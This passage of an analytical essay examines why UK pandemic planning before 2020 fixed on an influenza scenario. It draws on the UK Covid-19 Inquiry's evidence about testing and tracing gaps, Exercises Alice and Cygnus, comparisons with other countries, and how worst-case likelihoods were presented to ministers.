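Nuclear engineers had faced a similar problem four decades earlier. A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so water has to keep flowing over it. When regulators and manufacturers considered the worst possible equipment failure, they concentrated on a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry the cooling water. They studied this accident thoroughly and designed plants to survive it.

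On 28 March 1979, a much smaller failure caused the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and cut the flow. Part of the core was left without water and was severely damaged.

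President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, criticised a preoccupation with large breaks and the attitude that if engineers could control those, they need not worry about analysing lesser accidents. A large break happens so fast that machines have to respond to it, so it hardly tests the operators' ability to diagnose a problem. A small leak can develop over hours, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening.

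This is the same mistake the UK made when it let influenza represent all pandemics. There had been a warning in both cases. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor wrote a memorandum about a similar incident at another plant, where operators had wrongly shut off the emergency cooling. He asked the company to send operators clear instructions, but it did not do so in time.

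The parallel is weaker on what was missing. The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The equipment designed for a large break could have dealt with the leak, and the operators needed better training to use it. In 2020 the UK lacked the equivalent of both the equipment and the training. Engineers also have a complete design of their plant and can work through its valves and pipes one at a time, whereas nobody has a complete list of the diseases that might emerge. Three Mile Island is good evidence that a larger scenario may fail to cover a smaller one, but little evidence of how easily British officials could have identified the scenario they lacked.

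### A limited budget for scenarios

Some of what officials built for influenza proved useful. Their work on excess deaths produced a framework for setting up temporary mortuaries, which local services used during the pandemic. The draft influenza bill became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, including clauses that made it quicker to certify and register deaths and to arrange cremations. Hammond's decision to keep both projects going through Operation Yellowhammer looks like a good one.

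Other useful capabilities had different origins. Wormald credits the UK Vaccine Network, in which the department had invested because of MERS, with helping to produce a vaccine against COVID-19. Operation Yellowhammer left behind trained staff, a round-the-clock centre for dealing with disruption to medical supplies, and the beginnings of the data dashboard that ministers used in the pandemic. These examples strongly support the officials' claim that capabilities can be useful in emergencies nobody had in mind. They also support preparing for a variety of events, since the UK got these capabilities by preparing for three very different ones: an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus outbreak and a disorderly exit from the European Union.

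The Government Office for Science offered a revised version of the defence at the end of the hearings. Its counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there was little value in asking whether past assessments had foreseen the right sort of pandemic, because nobody could predict the next one precisely. He said the government should start with capabilities instead. It cannot stockpile a drug that does not exist, for example, but it can maintain the means to test, manufacture and distribute one quickly. He listed testing and tracing among the things to assess, and acknowledged that the UK had had to build both largely from scratch.

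This is a better position than the one officials held before 2020, but planners still need scenarios. A government that decides it needs contact tracers must also decide how many, and to do that it has to imagine an outbreak of a certain size and speed.

Hammond's point about capacity therefore holds, and it applies to which scenarios to choose as well as how many. The UK had room for two disease scenarios, and it used the second for an outbreak that was smaller than the influenza pandemic in almost every respect. It could instead have planned for a pandemic with no effective drugs, in which people spread the infection before they felt ill and contact tracing could slow it down. That scenario would have filled most of the gaps in the table without adding to the number the secretariat had to manage. It would also have covered much of what the small outbreak required, apart from specialist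 units for diseases such as Ebola.

The expense would have come later, in paying for laboratories and contact tracers that might stand idle for years. The health department's board had discussed this kind of spending in September 2016, when it reviewed pandemic influenza and high consequence infectious diseases together. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the paper for the meeting included an estimate that a severe influenza pandemic would put between 300,000 and 1.2 million people in hospital, and a question for members about how much money, time and effort they wanted to spend on "insurance against these risks".

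## Was the missing scenario or missing prevention to blame?

In September 2016, the health department's board considered an estimate of hospital patients that assumed mass infection. According to Hallett, members recognised at the same meeting that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would be very difficult. The department had begun to study how East Asian countries ran quarantine, but it paused that work when it had to choose between projects and had not resumed it by 2020.

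Hancock thought this neglect of prevention was the bigger error, because officials had come to see mass illness as inevitable and so planned to treat the sick and manage the dead. If he is right, adding a coronavirus pandemic to the assessments might only have led them to make the same kind of plans for a second disease.

### A strategy for coping

Hancock complained that the National Risk Register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill in a pandemic and mentioned nothing that might prevent it. He called this a failure of "doctrine", and Jeremy Hunt, Health Secretary from 2012 to 2018, agreed. Both men had some incentive to favour this explanation, since it spread the blame among everyone who had accepted the doctrine. In 2017, when Hunt was in charge of the department, ministers had reaffirmed the policy of relying on public advice, with legal compulsion as a last resort.

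The documents support them, however. In the 2011 influenza strategy, the department wrote that containing a new virus in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK would almost certainly be impossible. It expected local measures against the spread to have very limited or partial success, and warned planners not to rely on them to buy time. The aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. At the upper end, that is about 50,000 extra deaths a week during those three weeks, in a country where about 12,000 people die in an ordinary week.

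Hallett distinguishes two ways to reduce such a toll. Under mitigation, a government delays and flattens an epidemic's peak so that hospitals can cope, but accepts that a similar number of people will eventually catch the disease. Under suppression, it tries to reverse the growth of infections. The department described the effectiveness of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression. Davies, the former Chief Medical Officer, told Hallett that it would have helped to look afresh at the basic principles, including whether to let influenza pass through the population.

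Whitty only "half" agreed with Hancock. He accepted that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but he thought they were also right to have a practical plan for when everything else failed. His second point deserves more weight than it usually gets, because even the countries that contained the virus best in 2020 had very large waves of infection later, mostly after they had vaccinated their populations.

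Edmunds traced the attitude to the influenza scenario itself, because it was largely unmitigated. Such an estimate is useful as a baseline from which planners can work out how much each measure would reduce the harm. For example, if a set of measures prevented a quarter of the illness in the 2019 scenario, there would be 8.2 million fewer cases and, at the same fatality rate, 205,000 fewer deaths. Ministers could weigh that reduction against the cost of the measures. Officials did not work out such reductions. Even in their variant with antiviral drugs, just as many people fell ill.

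Officials therefore used the figures mainly to decide how many patients and bodies the country should be able to handle. They never produced a companion estimate that included the effect of countermeasures.

### Walport's warnings

Walport, the government's chief scientist, had pointed this out in October 2013, when he wrote to Cameron recommending that he approve that year's National Risk Assessment and listed ways to strengthen it. He thought the government used the assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up after them, but only "variably" to decide how to prevent or mitigate them. He made similar points to Cabinet Office officials in June and October 2014, and said in his evidence to Hallett that he had begun to sound like a broken record.

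Officials did not dispute the point. At Civil Contingencies Secretariat workshops in 2014, participants recommended focusing more on what the country wanted to prevent and whether it could scale up its capabilities. The Cabinet Office repeated the aim during its 2015 review of national security. In March 2017, a steering board met to oversee the method for what became the 2019 assessment. According to the minutes, members thought it "admirable" to support decisions about prevention, but did not want this to make the document less agile.

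Walport was writing about every kind of risk, and he did not predict that the UK would lack contact tracers. But his criticism is better evidence than Hancock's, because he made it before the pandemic and to people who could have acted on it. It also shows that people at the top of government could know about a flaw in the assessments for years without anyone correcting it.

### Whether influenza could be stopped

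The officials' pessimism was much more reasonable for influenza than for some other diseases. People who catch influenza typically infect others about three days later, so tracers have very little time to find and isolate contacts. The interval was more than a week for SARS and around five days for COVID-19, though much of the spread of COVID-19 happened before symptoms appeared.

Other experts shared the UK's view of influenza. In October 2019, the World Health Organization issued guidance recommending against routine contact tracing in an influenza pandemic and against quarantining people who had been exposed. In 2006, Donald Henderson, who had directed the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and three American colleagues (Thomas Inglesby, Jennifer Nuzzo and Tara O'Toole) reviewed measures against pandemic influenza and found no good evidence that large-scale quarantine would slow it. They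 thought such quarantine would do so much harm that governments should stop considering it, and that communities cope best with an epidemic when normal life is disrupted least.

This is close to the reasoning behind the 2011 strategy, in which the government proposed to encourage healthy people to carry on with their daily lives for as long as possible. Anyone who accepts it can argue that ministers dropped a considered plan in March 2020 for one that nobody had examined. Hallett's findings partly support this argument. She writes that the strategy was never properly tested, because the government effectively abandoned it instead of adapting it. Woolhouse told her that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines on when to use it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. An official board later estimated that the UK economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because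 of lockdown.

But Henderson and his colleagues were writing about influenza, and a planner who applies their conclusion to another disease has to show that the disease spreads in a similar way. Inglesby himself supported strict distancing against the coronavirus in 2020. Under the strategy, people would also have carried on as normal, without effective antivirals, while they waited for a vaccine. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the government should have compared the harms and benefits of compulsory measures before it needed them. Hallett agrees, and thinks a lockdown should be a last resort.

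The two explanations for the UK's failure are therefore hard to separate. Officials focused on a disease that is unusually difficult to contain, concluded that containment would fail, and applied this conclusion to pandemics in general. A second pandemic scenario with slower transmission might have exposed the mistake, or a planner might have exposed it by asking what it would take to stop influenza.

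### What the UK had in early 2020

If Hallett is right, officials who had imagined only a small outbreak should at least have built a small tracing system. Figures from early 2020 suggest they had not done even that. According to the minutes of the government's scientific advisory group for 18 February, Public Health England could cope with five new coronavirus cases a week, with 800 contacts to isolate. Modelling suggested it might be able to handle 50 cases and 8,000 contacts, but the group wanted the agency's operational staff to check this.

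Tracers handling five cases a week would have needed more than seven years to deal with the 2,000 cases in the emerging disease scenario. Even if the cases had arrived evenly over a year, there would have been nearly 40 a week. Specialist beds were scarce too. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England commissioned four centres for patients with dangerous airborne infections, each routinely providing two beds. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England from 2012 to 2020, told Hallett that his agency regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale".

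So a good part of the shortfall was that the UK lacked the capability its own scenario called for. Officials may have thought an outbreak of 2,000 cases so unlikely that they could improvise a response. If so, they might well have thought the same about an outbreak of two million.

The UK had more existing resources to draw on for testing. At a meeting of the government's influenza modellers in January 2017, Public Health England acknowledged that laboratories might run short of capacity in an outbreak, but was confident that it had done everything possible to address this. It thought it was unlikely to use private laboratories. Selbie confirmed that the agency took no steps before the pandemic to prepare for a surge. Counsel for the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that 44 NHS laboratories could already run diagnostic tests and that the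 government did not make full use of them. He made the same complaint about local government contact tracers.

The Inquiry returned to the subject in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report describes how British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020, but poor coordination between laboratories led to a temporary halt in widespread community testing by March. The halt left ministers with little information about how fast the virus was spreading. The government also stopped contact tracing on 12 March. GCN Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) puts the total budget for testing, tracing and isolation at £37 billion. A standing system would have cost far less, but the figure gives an idea of what was at stake in the decision not to have one.

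A pandemic-scale scenario that required mass testing might have prompted someone to count the laboratories in advance and decide who would coordinate them. That would have taken little effort, but it would not have made Public Health England any more willing to use other organisations' laboratories.

The influenza scenario called for protective equipment and the government stockpiled it, but the stockpiles still fell short. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported in November 2020 that the central stockpiles held two weeks' supply or less of most types of equipment the NHS and social care needed. They contained no gowns, although in June 2019 the government's advisers on respiratory viruses had recommended adding them. That recommendation was for an influenza stockpile, so the missing scenario does not explain the missing gowns.

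Wormald told Hallett that the UK never ran out of protective equipment nationally, but accepted that there were local shortages and that some staff had to use the wrong kind. The British Medical Association later surveyed more than 600 doctors with long COVID. Of those who caught the virus in the first wave, 77% believed they had done so at work, and only 16% of all respondents had had access to the most protective type of respirator when they were infected. Doctors with long COVID are not a representative sample, and they were recalling events from up to three years earlier. Still, the association's counsel argued that the stockpile reflected cost more than safety, and a different scenario would not have settled that argument. *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (Irish Times, 2026) reports the Inquiry's finding on the emergency buying that followed.

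The UK was no better prepared at its borders. In 2017 Public Health England reviewed health services at ports, found no document explaining how the agencies there should work together, and then wrote a description of their roles. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, but had not completed it when the pandemic began. Hancock thought the law was part of the problem, because the UK government controls the border while the devolved governments control health measures there.

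### Depleted services

The trade unions and the doctors offered a simpler explanation, that money mattered more than either the scenario or the doctrine. Counsel for the Trades Union Congress told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that no plan could have made up for public services that a decade of budget cuts had stretched to breaking point. Dame Jenny Harries, head of the agency that replaced Public Health England, testified that the old agency's funding fell by 40% in real terms over its life. The Royal College of Nursing said that the UK entered the pandemic 50,000 nurses short. Davies thought the NHS had no resilience, and ranked the UK bottom among comparable countries for doctors, nurses, beds and ventilators.

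Both organisations represent the people whose pay and staffing were at issue, but independent witnesses gave Hallett similar evidence. Clare Bambra and Sir Michael Marmot, who study health inequalities, concluded that the UK entered the pandemic with depleted public services, stalled improvements in health, and worsening health among the poorest. People in poor health were more likely to die once infected, whatever the disease and however well officials had described it beforehand.

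George Osborne, the Chancellor who made many of the cuts, replied that a contingency plan is no use if a country cannot pay for it. He argued that sounder public finances had allowed the government to borrow so heavily in 2020. Hallett treats funding as a matter for elected politicians, though she accepts that funding levels limited how far health services could expand.

The cuts explain the pressure on hospitals much better than they explain the lack of contact tracing. If Public Health England's tracing capacity had shrunk in line with its budget, restoring the money would have raised that capacity from five cases a week to about eight. The agency never planned to trace contacts on a mass scale, even when it had more money. But the staff shortage affected prevention in another way, because managers kept postponing work on emergencies that might not happen. That is how the department came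 to shelve its study of quarantine.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Officials had considered a coronavirus outbreak in some detail. In February 2016, eight months before Exercise Cygnus tested the response to influenza, the health department and its agencies met in London for Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS in England.

| | Exercise Alice | Exercise Cygnus |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | MERS, a coronavirus | Influenza |
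| Starting point | Three patients in hospital | Seventh week of a pandemic |
| Scale | 50 confirmed cases, about 650 contacts | Up to half the population affected, 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths |
| Outcome | 12 actions | 22 detailed lessons |
| Oversight afterwards | The department left the actions unallocated | A board of officials, reporting to ministers |
| Unfinished work | Included the briefing on South Korea and the quarantine plan | 14 of the 22 lessons, as of June 2020 |

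The participants in Alice asked how South Korea had dealt with its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether to make isolation compulsory, whether to use hotels for it, and what the law allowed. They thought a pragmatic solution would be to ask people to isolate at home and have health protection specialists contact them daily. The actions they agreed included a plan to increase testing capacity, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation, all of which would have been very useful to the government when Covid arrived four years later.

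Wormald told Hallett that his department had carried out some of the actions in part. It had not written the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. In a September 2020 review of its own performance, the department said that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have done much of the work, did not learn until autumn 2022 that Alice had taken place.

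These ideas were not new. Officials at Exercise Shipshape in June 2003, just after the first British SARS case, noted the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks and a national plan. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency recorded that such measures had controlled SARS elsewhere without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment, and that the UK would need many more staff to do the same in a large outbreak.

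In Exercise Alice, officials imagined a coronavirus outbreak and identified several of the right measures, but did not finish the work. This weakens the view that they failed because they never imagined a coronavirus. However, the exercise had only 50 cases, and a country can isolate their 650 contacts without building anything new. Hallett found no exercise anywhere in the UK that tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new disease, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

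Cygnus had the scale that Alice lacked, but it began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, too late for participants to practise stopping the virus. They concluded that the UK could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. When ministers discussed influenza in February 2017, they agreed that officials should look at more radical ways to control transmission, and at detailed scenarios for pandemics with different characteristics. Officials left both items out of the work plan they drew up two months later, and so missed a chance to plan for prevention and for a wider range of diseases.

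The unequal follow-up is some evidence that scenarios matter, since influenza was at the top of the grid and MERS fell under the "moderate" entry. A coronavirus pandemic rated as highly as influenza would presumably have received similar attention. But even with that attention, officials left nearly two-thirds of the lessons from Cygnus unfinished, and they were already behind schedule before they turned to Operation Yellowhammer.

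### Countries that contained the virus

In response to its MERS outbreak, South Korea had added isolation beds and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could increase testing quickly. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, the country found and isolated infectious people early. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, expanded testing, quarantined people who had been exposed and restricted international travel. Hallett was struck that planners in both places believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure.

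In an analysis of Hallett's report, The Herald also includes Japan among the countries where testing, tracing and isolation could replace a lockdown. Japan is a weaker example because it tested relatively few people in early 2020 and had almost entirely avoided SARS and MERS.

South Korea and Taiwan are good evidence that containment was possible and that the UK could have prepared for it, but poor evidence of what a written scenario would have achieved. Both had lived through a frightening outbreak, which gives ministers and the public a reason to spend money that a line in a classified document does not. After 2015, South Korean law also allowed tracers to use phone location and card payment data, a power that British voters might have refused to grant. Wormald attributes the difference to scale, saying South Korea could contain a dangerous infection at a much higher number of cases than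 the UK could. That capability required a political decision to pay for it.

New Zealand and Australia also had pandemic plans for influenza, so they help to separate the effect of planning for influenza from the effect of assuming that a pandemic could not be stopped. New Zealand's plan, last revised in 2017, put border controls ("keep it out") and the control of clusters ("stamp it out") before the phase for managing widespread illness. Planners expected these measures to delay an influenza pandemic more than to defeat it, and the government settled on eliminating the coronavirus only in March 2020, but the measures were already in the plan. Australia adapted its own influenza plan to the new virus in February 2020. The two governments closed their borders to most foreigners on 19 and 20 March.

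Official inquiries in New Zealand and Australia reported in the autumn of 2024. New Zealand's royal commission credited the elimination strategy with saving many lives, and the Australian inquiry praised much of the early response. Both considered the existing plans inadequate, because planners had not prepared for such long border closures or for restrictions on this scale. The two countries had planned for the same scenario as the UK, and succeeded because they improvised better.

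They also had several advantages that had little to do with planning. Both are in effect remote islands, with far fewer travellers than London's airports handle. The virus reached them later and in smaller numbers, so they could watch events in Italy before they had to decide how to respond. New Zealand ordered its people to stay at home on 25 March, only two days after the UK, but it had not yet recorded a death from COVID-19, while the UK had already recorded more than 300 when it gave its order.

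Speed was partly a choice, though. NEN's *COVID verdict* reported in November 2025 that Hallett summed up the response of the UK's governments as "too little, too late". Ministers can act early or late whatever the quality of their scenario, and some of the deaths she had in mind are attributable to decisions in February and March 2020, regardless of what officials had written in 2019. She still thinks scenarios make such decisions quicker. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces part of her second report, in which planning for multiple scenarios is the first lesson listed for a future emergency.

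Germany comes closest to a direct test of that belief. In 2012 officials led by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, wrote a risk analysis of a pandemic caused by an invented relative of the SARS virus. In the scenario, the pandemic came in three waves over three years and killed at least 7.5 million people in Germany. The government sent the analysis to parliament in January 2013. Germany therefore had the scenario the UK lacked, though it had almost no experience of SARS. Yet German hospitals and surgeries ran short of masks and protective clothing in the spring of 2020, and the government did not decide to create a national reserve until that June. Germany tested more people than the UK at first and had fewer deaths in the first wave, but its many laboratories and local health offices existed long before the analysis.

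A British version would probably have led to an exercise, a board and a list of lessons, with about a third of the lessons completed by 2020, much as happened with influenza after Cygnus. Completing even a third could have helped, because some of the missing preparations would have cost very little. Counsel for the British Medical Association said that when the pandemic began, the government had no up-to-date contact list for the local directors of public health, who were trained to trace contacts.

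## Likelihood, ranking and worst cases read as forecasts

An up-to-date contact list would have cost almost nothing, but most preparations compete for money and for ministers' attention. Busy ministers rarely study a full risk entry. They usually see a death toll, a likelihood and a position on a grid, so even a carefully written scenario can mislead them.

### The 2018 briefing

When Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, Wormald gave him a "day one" briefing. It came with a note, quoted by Hallett, from Clara Swinson, the department's director general for global and public health. Swinson told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. She put the likelihood of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. She put the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

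Each figure is defensible separately, but the two describe different events. The 3% is the annual chance of any influenza pandemic, and the 750,000 is the death toll of the worst one. A minister who combined them would have thought the worst case had about a 14% chance of happening within five years (1 − 0.97⁵). The same department had put that chance at roughly 5% in the 2016 assessment.

Multiplying the two figures gives the expected deaths, meaning the average per year over a very long period:

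0.03 × 750,000 = 22,500 deaths a year

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, lists British deaths in past pandemics, so it is possible to check this against history. The three pandemics that Swinson counted killed about 228,000 people from 1918, 5,000 from 1957 and 37,500 from 1968. Spread over the century, that is:

(228,000 + 5,000 + 37,500) ÷ 100 = 2,705 deaths a year

The briefing therefore implied a risk more than eight times the historical average. Adjusting the old death tolls for today's larger population raises the average only to about 4,000. Even with COVID-19 and the smaller influenza pandemics of 1977 and 2009 included, the average from 1918 to 2023 is about 4,700.

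Pairing the wrong figures explains only part of the gap, because the worst case also involved more than three times as many deaths as the 1918 pandemic caused in the UK. At a fatality rate of 2.5%, that pandemic's 228,000 UK deaths would mean that about nine million people fell ill, roughly a fifth of the population at the time. The scenario used the same fatality rate but assumed that half the population would fall ill, a combination that officials considered unlikely.

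The historical average is also unreliable. The 1918 pandemic accounts for 84% of the deaths in that calculation, and without it the average falls to 425 a year. A century is also too short to include every kind of pandemic. Officials wrote in the 2016 influenza entry, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), that they knew of no link between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how severe it is, so pandemics much worse than the worst case were possible. The true average could well be higher than 2,705, but the method Swinson's note suggests could not produce 22,500.

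The mistake probably did little direct harm, since it exaggerated a risk that was already at the top of the list. But Hancock learned nothing from the note about pandemics between a mild one and the worst case. As the UK government's technical report on COVID-19 points out, pandemics as severe as the worst case are rare, but less severe ones still do significant damage. The 1968 pandemic killed 37,500 people in the UK, and a minister might want to prepare differently for that than for 750,000 deaths.

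### Splitting a risk into several entries

Swinson attached the likelihood of a whole group of events to its most extreme member. Officials could make the opposite mistake by dividing the group into separate entries and ranking each one on its own likelihood. They could easily do this if they followed Hallett's advice to write more scenarios but kept ranking them in the old way.

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year and every type of pandemic would kill 300,000 people.

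| Entry (all figures invented) | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Rank with one pandemic entry | Rank with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pandemic | 2% | 300,000 | 6,000 | 1 | n/a |
| Heatwave | 50% | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Power failure | 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Influenza pandemic | 0.8% | 300,000 | 2,400 | n/a | 3 |
| Coronavirus pandemic | 0.5% | 300,000 | 1,500 | n/a | 4 |
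| Other respiratory pandemic | 0.4% | 300,000 | 1,200 | n/a | 5 |
| Non-respiratory pandemic | 0.3% | 300,000 | 900 | n/a | 6 |

The four pandemic entries still add up to 6,000 expected deaths a year, but heatwaves and power failures now rank above each one. A minister who followed the ranking and had enough money for only two risks would spend nothing on pandemics.

The same thing could happen on the UK's five-by-five grid. A 2% annual chance is nearly 10% over five years, which would have scored 4 for likelihood in 2016. Each of the four separate pandemics would have scored 3. If officials divided the risk finely enough, some entries would fall below the minimum likelihood and drop out of the assessment. A department that wanted more attention could instead merge its risks into one alarming entry.

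Officials can solve this by adding the scenarios' likelihoods together to rank pandemics against risks such as floods, then planning for each scenario separately. The 2019 influenza entry partly followed this approach, with its variants grouped under one position on the grid.

### How much likelihood should count

Another response is to rely less on likelihood. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because it is hard to assess with confidence across all risks. The Academy wanted decisions to depend on impact and on how well prepared the country was. Sir Oliver Letwin, a minister from 2010 to 2016 whose responsibilities included resilience, told Hallett that focusing on likelihood was a mistake, because a very unlikely event with a huge impact will still have that impact if it happens. Walport and Vallance also thought so,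 and Hallett agreed with them.

The history of pandemics supports the academy's point about confidence. Even the number of past pandemics is uncertain. Swinson counted three influenza pandemics in the 20th century, the UK government's science summary listed four in the past hundred years, and Hallett's table lists five since 1918. The summary describes pandemics as rare and apparently random. If they arrive at random and at a constant rate, three in a century give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.8% for the annual rate. For a pandemic like that of 1918, which happened once, the interval is about 0.025% to 5.6%. The top of that range is more than 200 times the bottom, yet officials had to reduce it to a single score.

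But every government has to consider likelihood. Suppose a stockpile would save 100,000 lives in a particular emergency. If the emergency has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the stockpile saves an average of 1,000 lives a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves an average of one. Somebody who looked only at impact would spend the same on the stockpile in both cases, and would probably put an asteroid strike at the top of the list. Letwin's argument applies to every imaginable catastrophe, so it is a good reason to keep rare events on the list, but it can't be used to decide how much to spend on each.

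Hallett also relies on likelihood when she calls a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable and another pandemic likely in the near to medium future. Planners need some idea of how probable a worst case is to decide whether it is "reasonable".

The academy objected only to likelihood as the main driver, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Officials need a more precise estimate of likelihood when they are considering more expensive measures. They can justify an up-to-date contact list for almost any emergency, but they need at least a rough idea of how often the country would use new laboratories before paying for ones that may stand idle for decades.

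Hallett also suggests working backwards from capabilities to risk. If the UK could test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, a pandemic would do less harm, and the assessment should show a lower risk. This approach also helps because one capability can serve several entries. In the invented example, a testing system that worked for all three respiratory pandemics would have a 1.7% chance of being useful each year, and should be judged on that figure rather than the 0.5% for coronavirus alone.

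### Swine flu and the Hine review

Dame Deirdre Hine, a former Chief Medical Officer for Wales, reviewed the UK's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, Hine (2010) noted that the planning framework had a worst case of 750,000 extra deaths. She wrote that, with resources under pressure, ministers would need to consider whether to make the extra investment required to cope with the full worst case. She recommended that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser convene a working group to review how officials calculated their planning scenarios, but did not propose a figure of her own.

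During the outbreak, people quoted much lower figures. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* gives 65,000 deaths as one worst case quoted in the UK. According to Williams (2010), the virus killed 457 people and made 800,000 ill. That worst case was more than 140 times the recorded toll. Straight Statistics adds, however, that swine flu was not as mild as many people came to believe.

A worst case should usually turn out to be too high, so this does not show that 65,000 was a bad estimate. One mild pandemic is also weak evidence about whether a severe one was plausible. But anyone who had taken the figure as a prediction would have concluded that the experts were wildly wrong, and might have trusted them less the next time. The response cost £1.2 billion, more than half of it spent in advance on vaccine deals, antivirals and equipment. Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective", which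 is a reasonable view of insurance that the country turned out not to need in full.

She was nevertheless uneasy about the term "reasonable worst case" because people could mistake one planning scenario for a prediction. Straight Statistics' *Dame Deirdre's still-unanswered questions on swine flu* reports that she wanted the government to rework the terminology and the science behind it. Officials kept the term, and Swinson was still using the 750,000 figure in 2018.

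The government did adopt another of Hine's recommendations, that ministers should receive a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, traces the consensus minutes that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies wrote throughout the COVID-19 pandemic to this recommendation. Whitty told her that the minutes were meant to give a central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion or uncertainty around it. This is a sensible way to brief ministers, who cannot settle disagreements between epidemiologists. In the first weeks of 2020, however, the Cabinet heard a great deal about the worst case and how unlikely it was, and much less about what the experts expected.

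### The worst case in February 2020

Lord Sedwill, who was Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, when the pandemic began, described those weeks in the hearing recorded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *8 November 2023* (2023). On 29 January, Whitty told COBR, the committee through which ministers manage emergencies, that the UK's planning assumptions came from the reasonable worst case. He said the virus would either stay within China or spread beyond it, causing something like a pandemic that would affect the UK.

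Whitty's second possibility was a grave conditional forecast. But according to Sedwill, the Cabinet also heard in late January and early February that the chance of the reasonable worst case was about 1 in 10. By the end of February the estimate was about 1 in 5. Hugo Keith, the Inquiry's lead counsel, suggested that the government had focused too much on the probability of the worst case and too little on what Whitty had said would happen, and Sedwill thought that was fair.

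On 6 February, Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, told the Cabinet that the government's response should remain measured. He said that the economic damage in a crisis often came from political overreaction, and gave the example of BSE, the cattle disease. Sedwill told the Inquiry that ministers thought this way partly because the scientific advice still described the worst case as very unlikely.

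A 1 in 10 chance of a pandemic on this scale was hardly reassuring. If the worst case meant the 820,000 deaths in the 2019 assessment, that chance implied 82,000 expected deaths, even if no other outcome caused any deaths. A 1 in 5 chance implied 164,000.

The other outcomes also involved deaths. Hallett interrupted to ask why nobody had considered a less severe but still bad case, with perhaps 500,000 deaths. Sedwill agreed that this was a problem, and said ministers would have thought about it differently if the briefing had given a much higher probability for a quarter as many casualties. A quarter of 820,000 is 205,000. More than 230,000 people have died of COVID-19 in the UK (Markson, 2023, *Sedwill*), so the outcome was close to the case that Sedwill says the Cabinet did not hear about.

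The probability of the worst case alone leaves out the chance of smaller but still severe outcomes. Suppose advisers had put the chance of at least 800,000 deaths at 10%, and the chance of between 200,000 and 800,000 at a further 35%. They could truthfully have told the Cabinet that the worst case was unlikely, but it would have been much more useful to say that there was nearly an even chance of at least 200,000 deaths. It is also unclear from Sedwill's account whether the 1 in 10 was the chance of a toll as high as the worst case or the chance of any severe epidemic in the UK, and a minister would need to know which.

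The worst-case death toll was unsettled. On 4 February, after a meeting with Johnson, Sedwill complained in a message to Wormald that he had just heard a figure of 600,000 deaths, twice the number he had been given the day before, and that "stupid decisions" had almost followed. Wormald replied that Whitty thought the reasonable worst case was 100,000 to 300,000. Keith pointed out that the government expected the virus to kill about 1% of those infected. If it infected 50% to 80% of the population, roughly 330,000 to 520,000 people would die. Sedwill said he had not done this calculation and would not have felt qualified to, because much depended on who caught the virus and whether the most vulnerable could be protected. He also thought the difference would not have changed any major decision, since any of these totals would have required extraordinary measures. That is true, but in early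 February the government was not preparing such measures for any of them.

Sedwill attributes this to two conversations going on at once. The Cabinet discussed the current situation and how likely a severe impact was, while COBR oversaw planning in case the worst happened. Ministers therefore heard that the worst case was unlikely and that plans existed for it. Sedwill knew of plans for managing large numbers of deaths and presumed that there were others, for example to protect vulnerable people, but none of these plans could have stopped the virus from spreading. He conceded that he and the Cabinet should have questioned the plans more carefully.

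On 28 February, Hammond sent Johnson a paper that described a global pandemic as increasingly likely and set out the reasonable worst case in detail, including infection of 80% of the population. Keith argued that by then the paper was really describing what was going to happen, because the government had accepted that it could only delay the peak and soften the worst effects. Sedwill did not think that was completely clear at the time, but he accepted that the top of government should have been more alarmed.

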